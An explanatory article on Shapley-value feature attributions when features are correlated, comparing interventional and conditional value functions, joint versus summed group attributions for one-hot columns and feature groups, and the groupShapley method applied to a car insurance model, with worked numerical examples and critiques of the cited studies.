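# Grouped, hierarchical and cohort Shapley attributions for correlated features

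## Shapley values and the difficulty with correlated features

A feature attribution divides a single prediction of a statistical model among the model's inputs, called features. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on their income, age and existing debts, and one applicant scores well above average. Her attribution gives each feature a number, positive if the feature raised her score and negative if it lowered it. In most methods the numbers add up to the difference between her score and a reference score, often the average over all applicants. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods of this kind and distinguish them from causal analysis. They write that most attributions record associations relative to some reference distribution, and become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

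The most thoroughly studied family of attributions takes its rule from game theory.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a team earns among its members. Lloyd Shapley derived it in *A value for n-person games* (1953, republished 2009), long before anyone applied it to predictive models. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three players. Alone, the players would earn 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together would earn 18, players 1 and 3 would earn 21, and players 2 and 3 would earn 23. All three together would earn 25. Paying each player what they could earn alone would cost 32, more than the team earns.

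Shapley's solution is to let the players arrive one at a time, credit each with the rise in earnings when they arrive, and average each player's credit over every possible order. Three players can arrive in six orders. Player 1 adds 7 in the four orders where he comes first or second, and 2 in the two orders where he comes last, so his value is 32/6, or about 5.3. The same calculation gives players 2 and 3 about 8.3 and 11.3, and the three values add up to 25.

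For d players, write v(S) for what a set S of players earns. The value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first is the probability that, in a random order of arrival, exactly the members of S come before i.

The main reason for preferring this rule to others is a uniqueness theorem. Only the Shapley value meets all four of these conditions, or axioms:

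- Efficiency: the values add up to what the whole team earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them get the same value.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if the team plays two games, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of his values in the two.

(Shapley himself listed three axioms, because one of his covers both efficiency and dummy.) The proof starts with a game in which a team earns an amount c if it includes every member of some set T, and nothing otherwise. The dummy axiom gives zero to everyone outside T, and symmetry and efficiency require the members of T to split c equally. Every game is a sum of games like this, so additivity determines its values.

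### What a model predicts from only some of its features

To apply the rule to a prediction, treat the features as the players and the prediction, measured from the average, as the team's earnings. The value function v(S) is then what the model predicts from the features in S alone. But a trained model needs all its inputs. It can't score an applicant whose age is left blank, so somebody has to decide what to fill in, and the four axioms don't determine the choice. The Shapley value is unique for a given game, but one model and one prediction can give rise to many games, a point Sundararajan and Najmi make in the title of *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019). Sarpong and Commey call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in this kind of attribution.

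Two forms of the value function are most common. The interventional form, often called marginal, fills in the unknown features from background data, such as records of the bank's past applicants, without regard to the known features. To compute v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ], we keep the applicant's own values on S, take the other values from a background record, run the model, and average the predictions over the background records. The conditional form, also called observational, averages the prediction over the unknown features given the values of the known ones: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. If S holds only the applicant's high income, the interventional form pairs that income with the debts and ages of all past applicants, rich and poor, while the conditional form pairs it only with the debts and ages that go with high incomes.

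The two forms agree when the features are independent, since knowing someone's income then reveals nothing about her debts. Correlation generally makes them differ, and an artificial example shows by how much.

Suppose a model's score is f = 2·x1 + x3. All features have mean zero, x2 is an exact copy of x1 that the model doesn't use, and x3 is independent of both. An applicant whose features all equal 1 scores 3, and the average score is 0. The value functions are as follows.

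| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 2 |
| x3 | 1 | 1 |
| x1, x2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1, x3 | 3 | 3 |
| x2, x3 | 1 | 3 |
| all | 3 | 3 |

The columns differ in the two rows where x2 is known and x1 is not. Under the interventional form, x2 adds 0 in every order, and the attributions for x1, x2 and x3 are 2, 0 and 1. Under the conditional form, learning x2 gives the same information as learning x1, because one is a copy of the other. Whichever is learned first adds 2, and the other adds 0. Each comes first in half of the orders, so the attributions are 1, 1 and 1.

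### The case for intervening

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, hold that 2, 0, 1 is the right kind of answer. They treat the model as a technical device whose inputs cause its output. To learn what one input does, they set it by hand and let the other inputs vary as they usually do. Observing that x2 equals 1 differs from setting it to 1, because the observation also gives information about x1. Using Judea Pearl's notation for causal questions, they show that the expected output after setting the inputs in S by hand is exactly the interventional v(S). The argument concerns only the device, so it requires no theory of how incomes and debts influence each other in the outside world.

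Janzing and colleagues use a simpler example than the one above, in which the model is f = x1, x1 is equally often 0 or 1, and x2 is a copy of x1. For a record with both features at 1, the conditional form gives x2 a value of 1/4, half of the gap between the prediction and its average. The interventional form gives it zero. The conditional result satisfies the dummy axiom, because that axiom applies to the game v, and x2 does change v in the conditional game. But it violates the stronger requirement they care about, that a feature which the function f ignores should get zero.

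Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized these attributions with their 2017 method, SHAP. They defined them with the conditional form but found it hard to compute, so they approximated it with the interventional form by assuming independent features. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and they wrote partly to stop others from changing the software in an attempt to improve it.

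The drawback is that the interventional form evaluates the model on records that could not exist. In the copied-feature example, it pairs the applicant's x2 with other people's x1. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, list what such mixing can produce with real data: a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below the diastolic, a graduation before a birth, or a house in the middle of a lake. The training data contain few or no such records, so training has not constrained the model's output on them.

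The impossible records do no harm in the example because f ignores x2 everywhere. But since x2 always equals x1, two other models, x1 + x2 + x3 and 7·x1 − 5·x2 + x3, give every real applicant the same score as f does. The interventional attributions for our applicant are 1, 1, 1 under the first and 7, −5, 1 under the second, while the conditional attributions are 1, 1, 1 for all three models. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, regard this as a practical problem for firms that retrain their models periodically, because two models with nearly the same predictions can have very different explanations. A defender of the interventional form can fairly reply that different functions ought to have different explanations, but this is unlikely to satisfy an applicant whose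 explanation changes after each retraining while the score stays the same.

A model can also be built to mislead an interventional method, which evaluates it on artificial inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a demonstration by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on a protected feature for realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

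### The case for conditioning

Defenders of the conditional form argue that if x2 reveals x1, anyone who knows x2 can predict the score, and an explanation that gives x2 no credit hides this. The classic case is redlining, where a lender leaves race out of a model but uses neighbourhood as a proxy for it. An interventional attribution must give race zero because the model never reads it, whereas a conditional attribution can give race credit and so expose the proxy.

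Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the effect on health survey data from 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional attribution for body mass index was zero. When the researchers included it among the features to explain, its conditional attribution was nonzero and those of the other features shrank. Whether this second result is a discovery or an error depends on what one wants to know. Chen and colleagues note that other tools, such as plain correlation analysis, can also find proxies.

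Conditioning has problems of its own, and the first is statistical. An exact calculation requires the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, for every possible set of known features. With d features there are 2^d sets, which is over a million for d = 20. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still describes these distributions as typically unknown, so they have to be approximated. The approximation is an extra model of the data, and its errors carry over into the explanation.

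Conditional attributions have another problem, which would remain even if the true distributions were known. They depend on which features are listed, as Kumar and colleagues prove using a redundant copy of a feature. For example, let a score be the product of two independent features A and B, both with mean zero and both equal to 1 for the person in question. Neither feature has any value without the other, so each gets 1/2. Now add a feature C that always equals B. A gets credit whenever B or C comes before it, which happens in four of the six orders, so its value rises to 2/3. B and C get 1/6 each. The predictions haven't changed, but A now has four times the attribution of B instead of an equal share. Kumar and colleagues imagine two fairness audits of the same function, where B is a sensitive feature and C is a duplicate that looks harmless. The auditors would report different attributions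 depending on whether they included C.

### A dilemma, or a choice of purpose

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two forms a "catch-22". The conditional form requires modelling how the features depend on one another and deciding which of them count as players. The interventional form makes the explanation depend on how the model behaves where there are no data. They recommend neither form and conclude that Shapley values are a poor measure of feature importance outside narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

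Chen and colleagues reply that each form is sound when it fits the purpose, and offer an experiment for each. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another from the top, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

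This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. In a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and feature means μᵢ, the interventional attribution is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), and setting feature i to its mean lowers the output by exactly that amount. The experiment scored rankings by this same drop in output, so the interventional ranking was almost certain to do best. The result does confirm that interventional values describe how this model uses its inputs, but it does not test whether a real applicant could change one feature without changing the features correlated with it.

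The second experiment concerns biology, where the researcher wants to understand the world rather than one fitted model. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a form of linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated cluster and drop the rest. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 true genes than interventional ones did, because they spread credit to genes the Lasso had dropped. But Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit by computing interventional attributions for an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the conditional quantities took six hours on a laptop.

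The purpose of an attribution matters, and a rejected applicant and a cancer biologist do seem to want different things from one. But many users want some of both, and the field has not settled on a default. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an ongoing debate about when to use each form. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard in the field, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the interventional form.

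### Credit for several features at once

Correlation also causes a more practical problem in interpreting the results. Suppose the data held ten identical copies of x1 in the score above instead of two. Each copy would get a conditional value of 0.2, and x3, with its value of 1, would rank first although it accounts for only a third of the score. Interventional values give the same ranking if the model spreads its weight evenly over the copies. Miroshnikov and colleagues observe that informative features can therefore end up at the bottom of a ranked list, below less useful but independent ones.

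An obvious remedy is to consider the copies together. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) starts from a partition of the features, which places each feature in exactly one group. For the copied-feature score, a natural partition puts x1 and x2 in one group and x3 in another. There are then two ways to credit a group.

A joint group attribution is the Shapley value of a group treated as one player. It uses the formula above with groups in place of features. If x1 and x2 form a group, the calculation includes v({x1, x2}) but never v({x1}). Combining d features into G groups reduces the number of sets to evaluate from 2^d to 2^G. Game theorists call the game between the groups the quotient game. A summed group attribution, which Jullum and colleagues call post-grouped, is the sum of the Shapley values of the group's features, computed with every feature as a separate player. Both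 calculations require a value function, which can be interventional or conditional.

Researchers have tried to ease the conflict over correlated features in three ways. The first assigns credit to groups of features, either by treating each group as a single unit or by summing its members' attributions. The second arranges features in a hierarchy and passes credit down it. The Owen value, for example, divides credit among groups and then within them. The third uses cohorts, replacing artificial records with the average prediction for real people who resemble the person whose prediction is being explained.

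## One categorical variable split into several columns

The simplest group of correlated features comes from splitting one categorical variable into several columns. Most models accept only numbers, so a variable such as house type (detached, terraced or flat) has to be converted before training. The usual method, one-hot encoding, replaces the variable with one 0/1 column per category. A terraced house has a 1 in the terraced column and a 0 in the other two. A variant called dummy encoding omits one column, because the others already determine it.

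Exactly one of these columns is 1 in each row, so any column can be computed from the others. They also clearly belong in one group, because they encode the same variable. Grouping should therefore help here if it helps with correlated features at all.

Explanations can read strangely when each column gets separate credit. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical model with one column for "smoker = yes" and another for "smoker = no". A non-smoker's low predicted risk of lung cancer can be credited twice, once to her being a non-smoker and once to her not being a smoker. To get one number for smoking, people commonly add the columns' Shapley values, which gives a summed group attribution. The alternative is a joint group attribution.

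### Houses of two types at once

The interventional value function can combine columns from two different houses. Suppose the explained house is detached and only the "detached" column is known. The method keeps the 1 in that column and takes the other two columns from a background record. If the background record is a flat, the resulting house is both detached and a flat. If the "terraced" and "flat" columns are known instead, the method keeps their 0s and takes another 0 for "detached" from the same background record, so the house has no type. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) describes the same defect in LIME, an explanation method that fits a simple model to randomly altered copies of a record. When LIME alters one-hot columns, it can produce people with two occupations or none.

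The conditional value function avoids such records because the known columns limit the values the unknown ones can take. But summing the columns' attributions still isn't safe, as a small example shows.

### A worked example

Let a house be of type A, B or C with equal chance, and let z be an independent variable that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, such as whether the house has a garden. The model outputs z if the type is A, and 0 otherwise. The house to explain has type A and z = 1, so its prediction is 1. The average prediction is 1/6, which leaves 5/6 to divide. The conditional value function depends on what is known about the type and about z:

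| Known about the type | z unknown | z known to be 1 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| not B (or not C) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| it is A | 1/2 | 1 |

If the type is one player, the middle row never occurs. The type adds 1/3 when it arrives first and 2/3 when it arrives after z, so it gets the average, 1/2. z adds 1/6 when it arrives first and 1/2 when it arrives after the type, so it gets 1/3.

When the three columns are separate players, there are four players in total, and z is equally likely to arrive in any position. Learning that column B is 0 rules out type B and leaves A and C equally likely, so the middle row now applies. If z arrives first, it adds 1/6. If it arrives second, it adds 1/2 after column A and 1/4 after column B or C, which averages 1/3. Any two columns determine the type, so z adds 1/2 in third or fourth place. Its share is the average of 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2, which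 is 3/8. That leaves 11/24 for the columns, of which A gets 19/72 and B and C get 7/72 each.

The split has lowered the credit for the type from 1/2 to 11/24. It has also raised the credit for z from 1/3 to 3/8, although z has nothing to do with the encoding. In this model z is worth more to someone who already knows that the type is A, and with three columns in the game z more often arrives after the type is known. Dummy encoding gives different numbers again, and they depend on which column the analyst omits:

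| Players that represent the type | Credit for the type | Credit for z |
|---|---|---|
| one player | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| columns A, B and C | 0.458 | 0.375 |
| columns A and B | 0.486 | 0.347 |
| columns B and C | 0.528 | 0.306 |

All four rows explain the same prediction for the same house. (The rows would agree if the model added an effect of the type to an effect of z. Here it multiplies them.)

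A further problem with interventional sums is that they depend on the model's output for impossible houses. Suppose the model multiplies z by column A and ignores the other columns. The columns' interventional values then add up to 1/2, and z gets 1/3. If the model instead outputs z only when column A is 1 and columns B and C are both 0, its prediction for every real house stays the same, but the columns add up to 5/9 and z gets 5/18. A joint attribution gives 1/2 and 1/3 for both programs, because it takes all three columns from either the explained house or a single background house, so no house has two types.

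### Is it wrong to add up the columns?

Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, argue that the common practice of summing the columns' Shapley values is wrong. They recommend treating the columns as one player and each other feature as its own player. Their proof covers a model with one numeric and one categorical variable. Knowing all the columns is the same as knowing the category, so the value function v takes the same values in the grouped game as in a game with the original variable. The group therefore gets the original variable's Shapley value, and the numeric feature's Shapley value is unchanged. Neither result holds in general when the columns are separate players.

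*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021), a follow-up by the same team, frames this as a principle of invariance. It shows that conditional Shapley values stay the same when a numeric feature is transformed smoothly and reversibly, such as by replacing a positive income with its logarithm, if the model makes the same predictions. One-hot encoding is also only a change of notation, but it breaks the invariance by changing the number of players, and grouping the columns restores it.

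The team simulated a model with three numeric features and one three-category variable, where the category determined the numeric features' coefficients. In the one case plotted in the first paper, the categorical variable's credit changed sign with the encoding. The follow-up compared all features' credits before and after encoding for 1,000 simulated records and found large errors for almost all of them. Dummy encoding did much worse than one-hot encoding.

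The first paper also tests a random forest on Adult, an extract of real census data, using marital status, type of employer, race and education. For 10% of 5,000 randomly chosen people, summed and joint attributions ranked the four variables differently. For one person, education ranked as important by the sum and unimportant by the joint value. The 10% needs some caution because it comes from the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for models built from decision trees. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that this version estimates neither the interventional nor the conditional value function, even with very large datasets, and can rank features differently for two trees that compute the same function. The census test therefore shows that the two ways of combining columns can disagree in software that people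 use, but not how often they would disagree if the value function were accurate.

Filom and colleagues work at a financial company in a country whose law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons. They prefer the interventional form of the Shapley value, and they also call summing the Shapley values of encoded columns a "common misconception". They prove that attributing credit to the columns jointly recovers the interventional Shapley value of the original variable. They also prove that summing the columns' Owen values, which divide credit first among variables and then among each variable's columns, gives the same total.

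The sum is a correct total for a game whose players are columns, so "false" is a strong word for it. The criticism assumes that the proper player is the variable, not the column. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023), a paper on credit for sets of variables, argues that merging some variables shouldn't change the credit of the rest, since the rest still have the same influence on the outcome. In the house example, merging the columns changes the credit of z from 3/8 to 1/3.

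This objection is weak for one-hot columns, because merging them only undoes a split that the software made, and z's credit before the split was 1/3. The objection is stronger for features that are really distinct, such as income and debts. These were never one variable, so merging them does not restore an original game.

One-hot columns can be attributed jointly without a new formula. Patel puts the encoding inside the model, so the explanation method handles 12 ordinary features while the random forest receives 106 columns. Occupation gets one attribution instead of 15, and every artificial record has exactly one occupation. Other impossible records remain, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate, because age and education are still separate players. For such records, the choice between the interventional and conditional forms is unchanged.

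### Merging categories to hide race

Someone has to choose the list of categories before a joint attribution can be computed. Hwang and colleagues examined what happens when a company chooses that list with an audit in mind. They used 2018 survey records from Virginia, with 46,144 records for predicting whether a person earns over $50,000 and 25,524 for predicting whether a person has public health insurance. The models were ensembles of decision trees. Age and race were the protected attributes, which are characteristics that the law may forbid using as the basis for a decision.

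One set of experiments changed a feature's representation and trained a new model each time. Dividing age into ranges moved its position in the feature ranking by as much as 20 places for some people. The income data have only eight features, so the ranking must count one-hot columns separately. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. Fewer ranges generally meant less credit for age. Merging all race categories except one lowered the average credit for race, whichever category was kept separate.

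The house example shows why merging has this effect even with a joint attribution. Suppose the model's owner merges types A and B and retrains, and the new model outputs z/2 for the merged type. The credit for our house's type falls from 1/2 to 1/8. The prediction for the house also falls, from 1 to 1/2, which would be easy to notice. So a company that wanted to hide race would look for categories it could merge while changing few decisions.

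In another set of experiments, Hwang and colleagues looked for groupings that would make a feature seem less important. They report keeping the model fixed and changing only the data given to the explanation method, although their formal description of the attack assumes a model trained on the altered feature. For age, they searched automatically through 300 sets of boundaries between ranges and kept the one that pushed age furthest down the ranking. This usually lowered age's rank more than ranges of equal width did. For race, they tried merging categories in various ways. On the insurance data, combining White and Black people into one category brought the credit for race close to zero.

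They measured the side effects by checking how often an explanation's numbers still added up to the model's original decision. The two agreed for at least 98% of people with race merged, and with age cut into two ranges, for 89% on the income data and 94% on the insurance data. The 98% figure is weak reassurance if race tips only a few decisions, because an explanation that ignores race will still match nearly all of them. The remaining 2% may include the people an auditor is looking for.

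These race figures come from adding up the attributions for the one-hot columns, a practice that Amoukou and colleagues reject. Merging also reduces the number of columns, so some of the change in credit could be an artefact like the one in the house example, though such an artefact is unlikely to explain a fall to almost zero.

Patel repeated part of this work on the Adult data, with a fixed random forest and 120 people. He replaced each age by the midpoint of its range, using three, five or ten ranges, and compared the change in credit with the variation from running the same explanation twice. With KernelSHAP, a sampling method for interventional values, the typical change in the credit for age was between 2.4 and 59 times that variation. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But the order of the features barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same, a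 much milder result than shifts of up to 20 places. The studies used different data and models, and Patel reports medians while the earlier study reports extremes. Patel's ranking also has only 12 entries, with no one-hot columns that age could drop below.

He also proves that, with KernelSHAP, converting ages to ranges before they reach a fixed model gives exactly the same values as explaining the original model for a person whose age is the midpoint of the range, against background records with their ages altered in the same way. So the explanation is accurate, but for a slightly different applicant. If a lender rejects a 30-year-old partly for her age, and the altered data record her only as under 50, her age no longer stands out from everybody else's.

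Neither study offers a technical defence. Hwang and colleagues recommend auditing data preparation as well as the model. In their scenario, the auditor sees only the prepared data, not the original ages or racial categories. Patel recommends recording the preparation with each explanation and warns against relying on accuracy checks. In his experiment, a standard measure of accuracy fell by at most 0.004, while the credit for age changed noticeably for most people.

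An auditor with access to the original records could expose an attack on a fixed model by running the explanation again with the original categories. Access would help less if the company had trained its model on merged categories. As with redlining, an interventional attribution would then give no credit to the distinction between the merged races, while a conditional attribution that included the original race variable as a player could still give it some.

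## groupShapley and a car insurance model

Separate variables, such as a driver's age and income, can also form a group. A model can have hundreds of features, and few people can use an explanation with hundreds of numbers. Jullum and colleagues at the Norwegian Computing Center propose dividing the features into a handful of groups and computing one number for each group. Their method, groupShapley, is the joint group attribution with a conditional value function.

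With G groups, the attribution of group g is

φ_g = Σ [ |T|! (G − |T| − 1)! / G! ] × [ v(T ∪ g) − v(T) ],

where the sum runs over all collections T of groups that leave out g. |T| counts groups, not features, and v(T) treats every feature in those groups as known.

Putting d features into G groups reduces the number of terms in the Shapley sum from 2^(d−1) to 2^(G−1). For 50 features in 5 groups, the number falls from about 560 trillion to 16. The remaining terms are no easier to estimate, a problem that Jullum and colleagues leave to other work.

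### Grouping by meaning or by dependence

Jullum and colleagues suggest two ways to group features. The first is to group features with a similar meaning or origin. For a model of house prices, they propose groups for the house itself, luxury amenities, location, surroundings and past sales, so the owner of a central flat might learn that its location raised the predicted price. The second is to use a clustering algorithm to group strongly dependent features, so that their shared credit is reported as one number. They write that there is "no gold standard" for grouping, and that explaining the same prediction with several partitions can help.

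In a workshop paper later in 2021, *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas prefer grouping features by meaning, because groups formed by dependence often have no practical meaning and are difficult to learn from. For example, a cluster of floor area, last sale price and air pollution may be statistically sound but has no obvious name.

The drawback of grouping features by meaning is that the groups usually remain correlated. Floor area belongs in the house group and last sale price in the past sales group, but large houses tend to have sold for more. An interventional value function will pair a mansion's floor area with the last sale price of a studio flat, and a conditional one will credit the sale price with what it reveals about the floor area. We therefore still have to choose between the two value functions, but the choice now matters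 only for dependence between groups. The workshop paper leaves the value function open at first and notes that the case for grouping does not depend on it. The choice matters less when features are grouped by dependence, because the two value functions give the same joint attributions when the groups are independent.

### When joint and summed attributions agree

Jullum and colleagues prove that joint and summed attributions agree if the model is additive across groups and the groups are statistically independent. A model is additive across groups if its output is a sum of functions that each use the features of only one group. Features within a group can interact or be correlated without affecting this result.

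To see why, write the model as f = f₁ + … + f_G, with one function per group. The value function is then also a sum with one part per group, and independence ensures that a group's part changes only when one of its own features becomes known. A group that arrives as one player raises its part from the average of f_g to the actual value of f_g, whoever arrived before it, so this difference is its joint attribution. If its features arrive separately, they raise the same part by the same total, in several steps. The total is the same in every order, and so it is also the sum of the features' Shapley values. (Under the same conditions, each feature's own value can be computed from f_g alone, without the other groups.)

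When groups depend on each other, a group's joint attribution can differ from the sum of its features' attributions. Suppose the model is f = x1, x2 and x3 are exact copies of x1, and all three have mean zero and equal 1 for the person in question. One group contains x1 and x2, and the other contains x3. Any one feature determines the prediction, so each feature gets 1/3, and the group sums are 2/3 and 1/3. When the groups are the players, either one determines the prediction, so each gets a joint attribution of 1/2.

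An interaction can have the same effect without any correlation. Let the model be x1·x2·x3, where the features are independent with mean zero, and all three equal 1 for this person. The expected product stays at zero until all three features are known, so only the last feature added changes it. The sums are again 2/3 and 1/3, and the joint attributions are again 1/2 and 1/2.

Both examples follow a general rule. The uniqueness proof for the Shapley value splits every game into simple ones, in which a team receives an amount c only if it includes every member of some set T. With features as players, the features in T split c equally. With groups as players, the groups that have a feature in T split c equally. The two methods agree when each of these groups has the same number of features in T. Otherwise, summing the feature values gives a larger share to groups with more features in T. The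 theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. For example, if all features are independent, a product of two features from different groups violates additivity, but both methods divide it in half.

### Three simulations

Jullum and colleagues ran three experiments to see how far the methods diverge. Each used ten normally distributed features and 100 test records. They split the features in two ways, into three groups of four, four and two features and into five pairs. For each record, they took the absolute difference between a group's joint and summed attributions and averaged it over the groups. They scaled every model to a standard deviation of 1 so the gaps would be comparable. They knew the true distribution of the features but approximated each conditional average with 1,000 random draws, so the measured gap is slightly above zero even where the theorem applies.

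The first experiment used a linear model with coefficients between −0.8 and 1.6. One version had no interactions, another added products of features from the same group, and a third added products of features from different groups. The researchers gave every pair of features the same correlation, either 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. Products across groups did not by themselves increase the gap, as the rule above predicts. Stronger correlation did, and the gap was larger and more variable with three groups than with five pairs. Jullum and colleagues suggest that larger groups add variance to the sums. The result is also consistent with the two methods coinciding when every feature is its own group, since pairs are closer to that case than groups of four.

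They present the gaps as box plots, without a table of values. A smaller example gives an idea of the size of the gaps. The model is again f = x1, but with three normal features that have standard deviation 1 and a common correlation ρ instead of being copies. Everything else is as in the copied example. The credit for the group that contains only x3 is as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Joint | Summed | Gap |
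|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.003 |
| 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.127 | 0.023 |
| 0.7 | 0.350 | 0.254 | 0.096 |
| 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.308 | 0.142 |

The gap is ρ²/(3(1 + ρ)). It is negligible when the correlation is weak, but at ρ = 0.9 the joint credit is nearly 50% larger than the summed credit.

In the second experiment, the model was a sum of the cosines of the ten features. The interactions had the form ab + ab² + a²b, again either within groups or between them. Without interactions, or with interactions only within groups, the results resembled those for the linear model. With interactions between groups, the gap between the two methods was large even for independent features and did not grow with correlation. Jullum and colleagues take this as evidence that non-linear interactions between groups make the methods differ.

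That conclusion is doubtful. Each interaction involves only two features, one from each of two groups, and when the features are independent both methods split it equally between the groups, however non-linear it is. The exact gap at zero correlation is therefore zero, and the large gap must have another source. It may be sampling error, since terms such as ab² occasionally take very large values, or the researchers may have run a model that differed from the printed formula. Interactions of three features, as in the product above, would have produced a real gap.

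The third experiment separated correlation within groups from correlation between them. It used the linear and cosine models with interactions inside groups only. The correlation within groups stayed at 0.87, while the correlation between groups took the same five values as before. The gap was small when the correlation between groups was small, despite the strong correlation within them. With three groups, every increase in the correlation between groups widened the gap, while with five pairs only strong correlation between groups did. This supports grouping by dependence, which aims to put the strong correlations inside the groups.

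### Four insurance customers

Jullum and colleagues used real, public data on 10,302 car insurance customers. After filling in missing values in five variables, they trained a random forest of 500 decision trees to predict whether a customer had made a claim. The average predicted probability of a claim was 0.273. In ten-fold cross-validation, the AUC was 0.815, which means the model ranked a random customer with a claim above a random customer without one about 81% of the time. For the workshop paper, they trained on 90% of the data, and the AUC on the remaining 10% was 0.835.

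They grouped the features by meaning:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Personal Information | 13, including age, gender, income, education, job, years in the job, children, children who drive and distance to work |
| Track Record | 4: claims in the past five years, motor vehicle record points, whether the driver lost their licence in the past seven years, time as a customer |
| Car Information | 4: value, age and type of the car, and whether it is red |

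Three groups have eight combinations, compared with about two million for 21 separate features. To estimate the average prediction when only the track record is known, the method fits a decision tree that sorts customers by track record. It then takes the personal and car information from customers in the same branch as the person in question.

The paper explains predictions for four customers. The first is a single mother of four, two of whom drive. She has an SUV, a 27-mile journey to work, one recent claim and three record points. Personal Information raised her predicted probability the most. The second is a 37-year-old father of two with ten record points, one claim and a revoked licence. Track Record raised his probability considerably. The third is a 60-year-old married doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims. Personal Information lowered his probability, while Track Record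 and, to a lesser extent, Car Information raised it. The fourth is a 50-year-old woman with a PhD, a minivan, no children at home and no previous claims. All three feature groups lowered her probability.

These results are plausible, but Jullum and colleagues infer more from them than the numbers support. They find the first customer's high attribution unsurprising given her travel distance and her two young drivers. The attribution is one number for 13 features and can't show which of them mattered. The fourth customer drives 42 miles to work, much further than the first, yet her Personal Information lowered the prediction. Distance may still have raised the prediction for both women, but nobody could tell from these explanations whether it did, or whether either woman's gender played a part.

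The partition also determines which impossible customers an interventional version of the method would create. Age and years in the job are both in Personal Information, so it would never pair a 20-year-old with someone else's 25 years in a job. But time as a customer is in Track Record, so it could pair a 20-year-old with someone else's 25 years as a customer. The conditional version avoids such combinations, but it credits Personal Information with whatever that group reveals about a customer's car and driving record.

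### Is there any reason to add up?

Jullum and colleagues say there is "no reason to prefer" summed attributions, because the sums take longer to compute and are not proper Shapley values.

The argument that grouping reduces computation is convincing for very large models. The workshop paper gives the example of a model that distinguishes 85 patients with inflammatory bowel disease from 42 healthy people by their gene activity. The researchers grouped the genes into published sets associated with particular biological processes. The model used genes from 23 of these sets, which contain 4,834 genes in all. Even 23 groups have over eight million combinations, so the researchers sampled 5,000. Separate Shapley values for thousands of genes would have been infeasible to compute, and most would probably have been close to zero.

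Another example is a model that predicts mortgage default from a year of daily bank balances, grouped into four quarters. A single day's attribution would mean little. The method fills in an unknown quarter with the same quarter from other customers, adjusted to join the known balances on either side. For one customer, the steady decline in the last two quarters raised the predicted risk most, although the volatile balances in the first quarter looked like the obvious warning sign.

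With 21 features, saving computation is a weaker reason to use groupShapley, because sampling can approximate the separate values. Anyone who wants those values anyway can then sum them within each group with almost no extra computation.

The objection that sums are not proper Shapley values is correct for the game between groups. But each sum is a total of proper Shapley values from the game between features, and it stays the same when the analyst regroups the other features, an advantage that Jullum and colleagues do not discuss. In the example with three copied features, separating x1 and x2 into two groups lowers the joint attribution of x3 from 1/2 to 1/3, while its summed attribution is 1/3 throughout. Likewise, an insurer that split Personal Information into family and work could change the car's joint attribution, even with the same customer, car and model. This sensitivity is awkward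 because Jullum and colleagues recommend trying several partitions.

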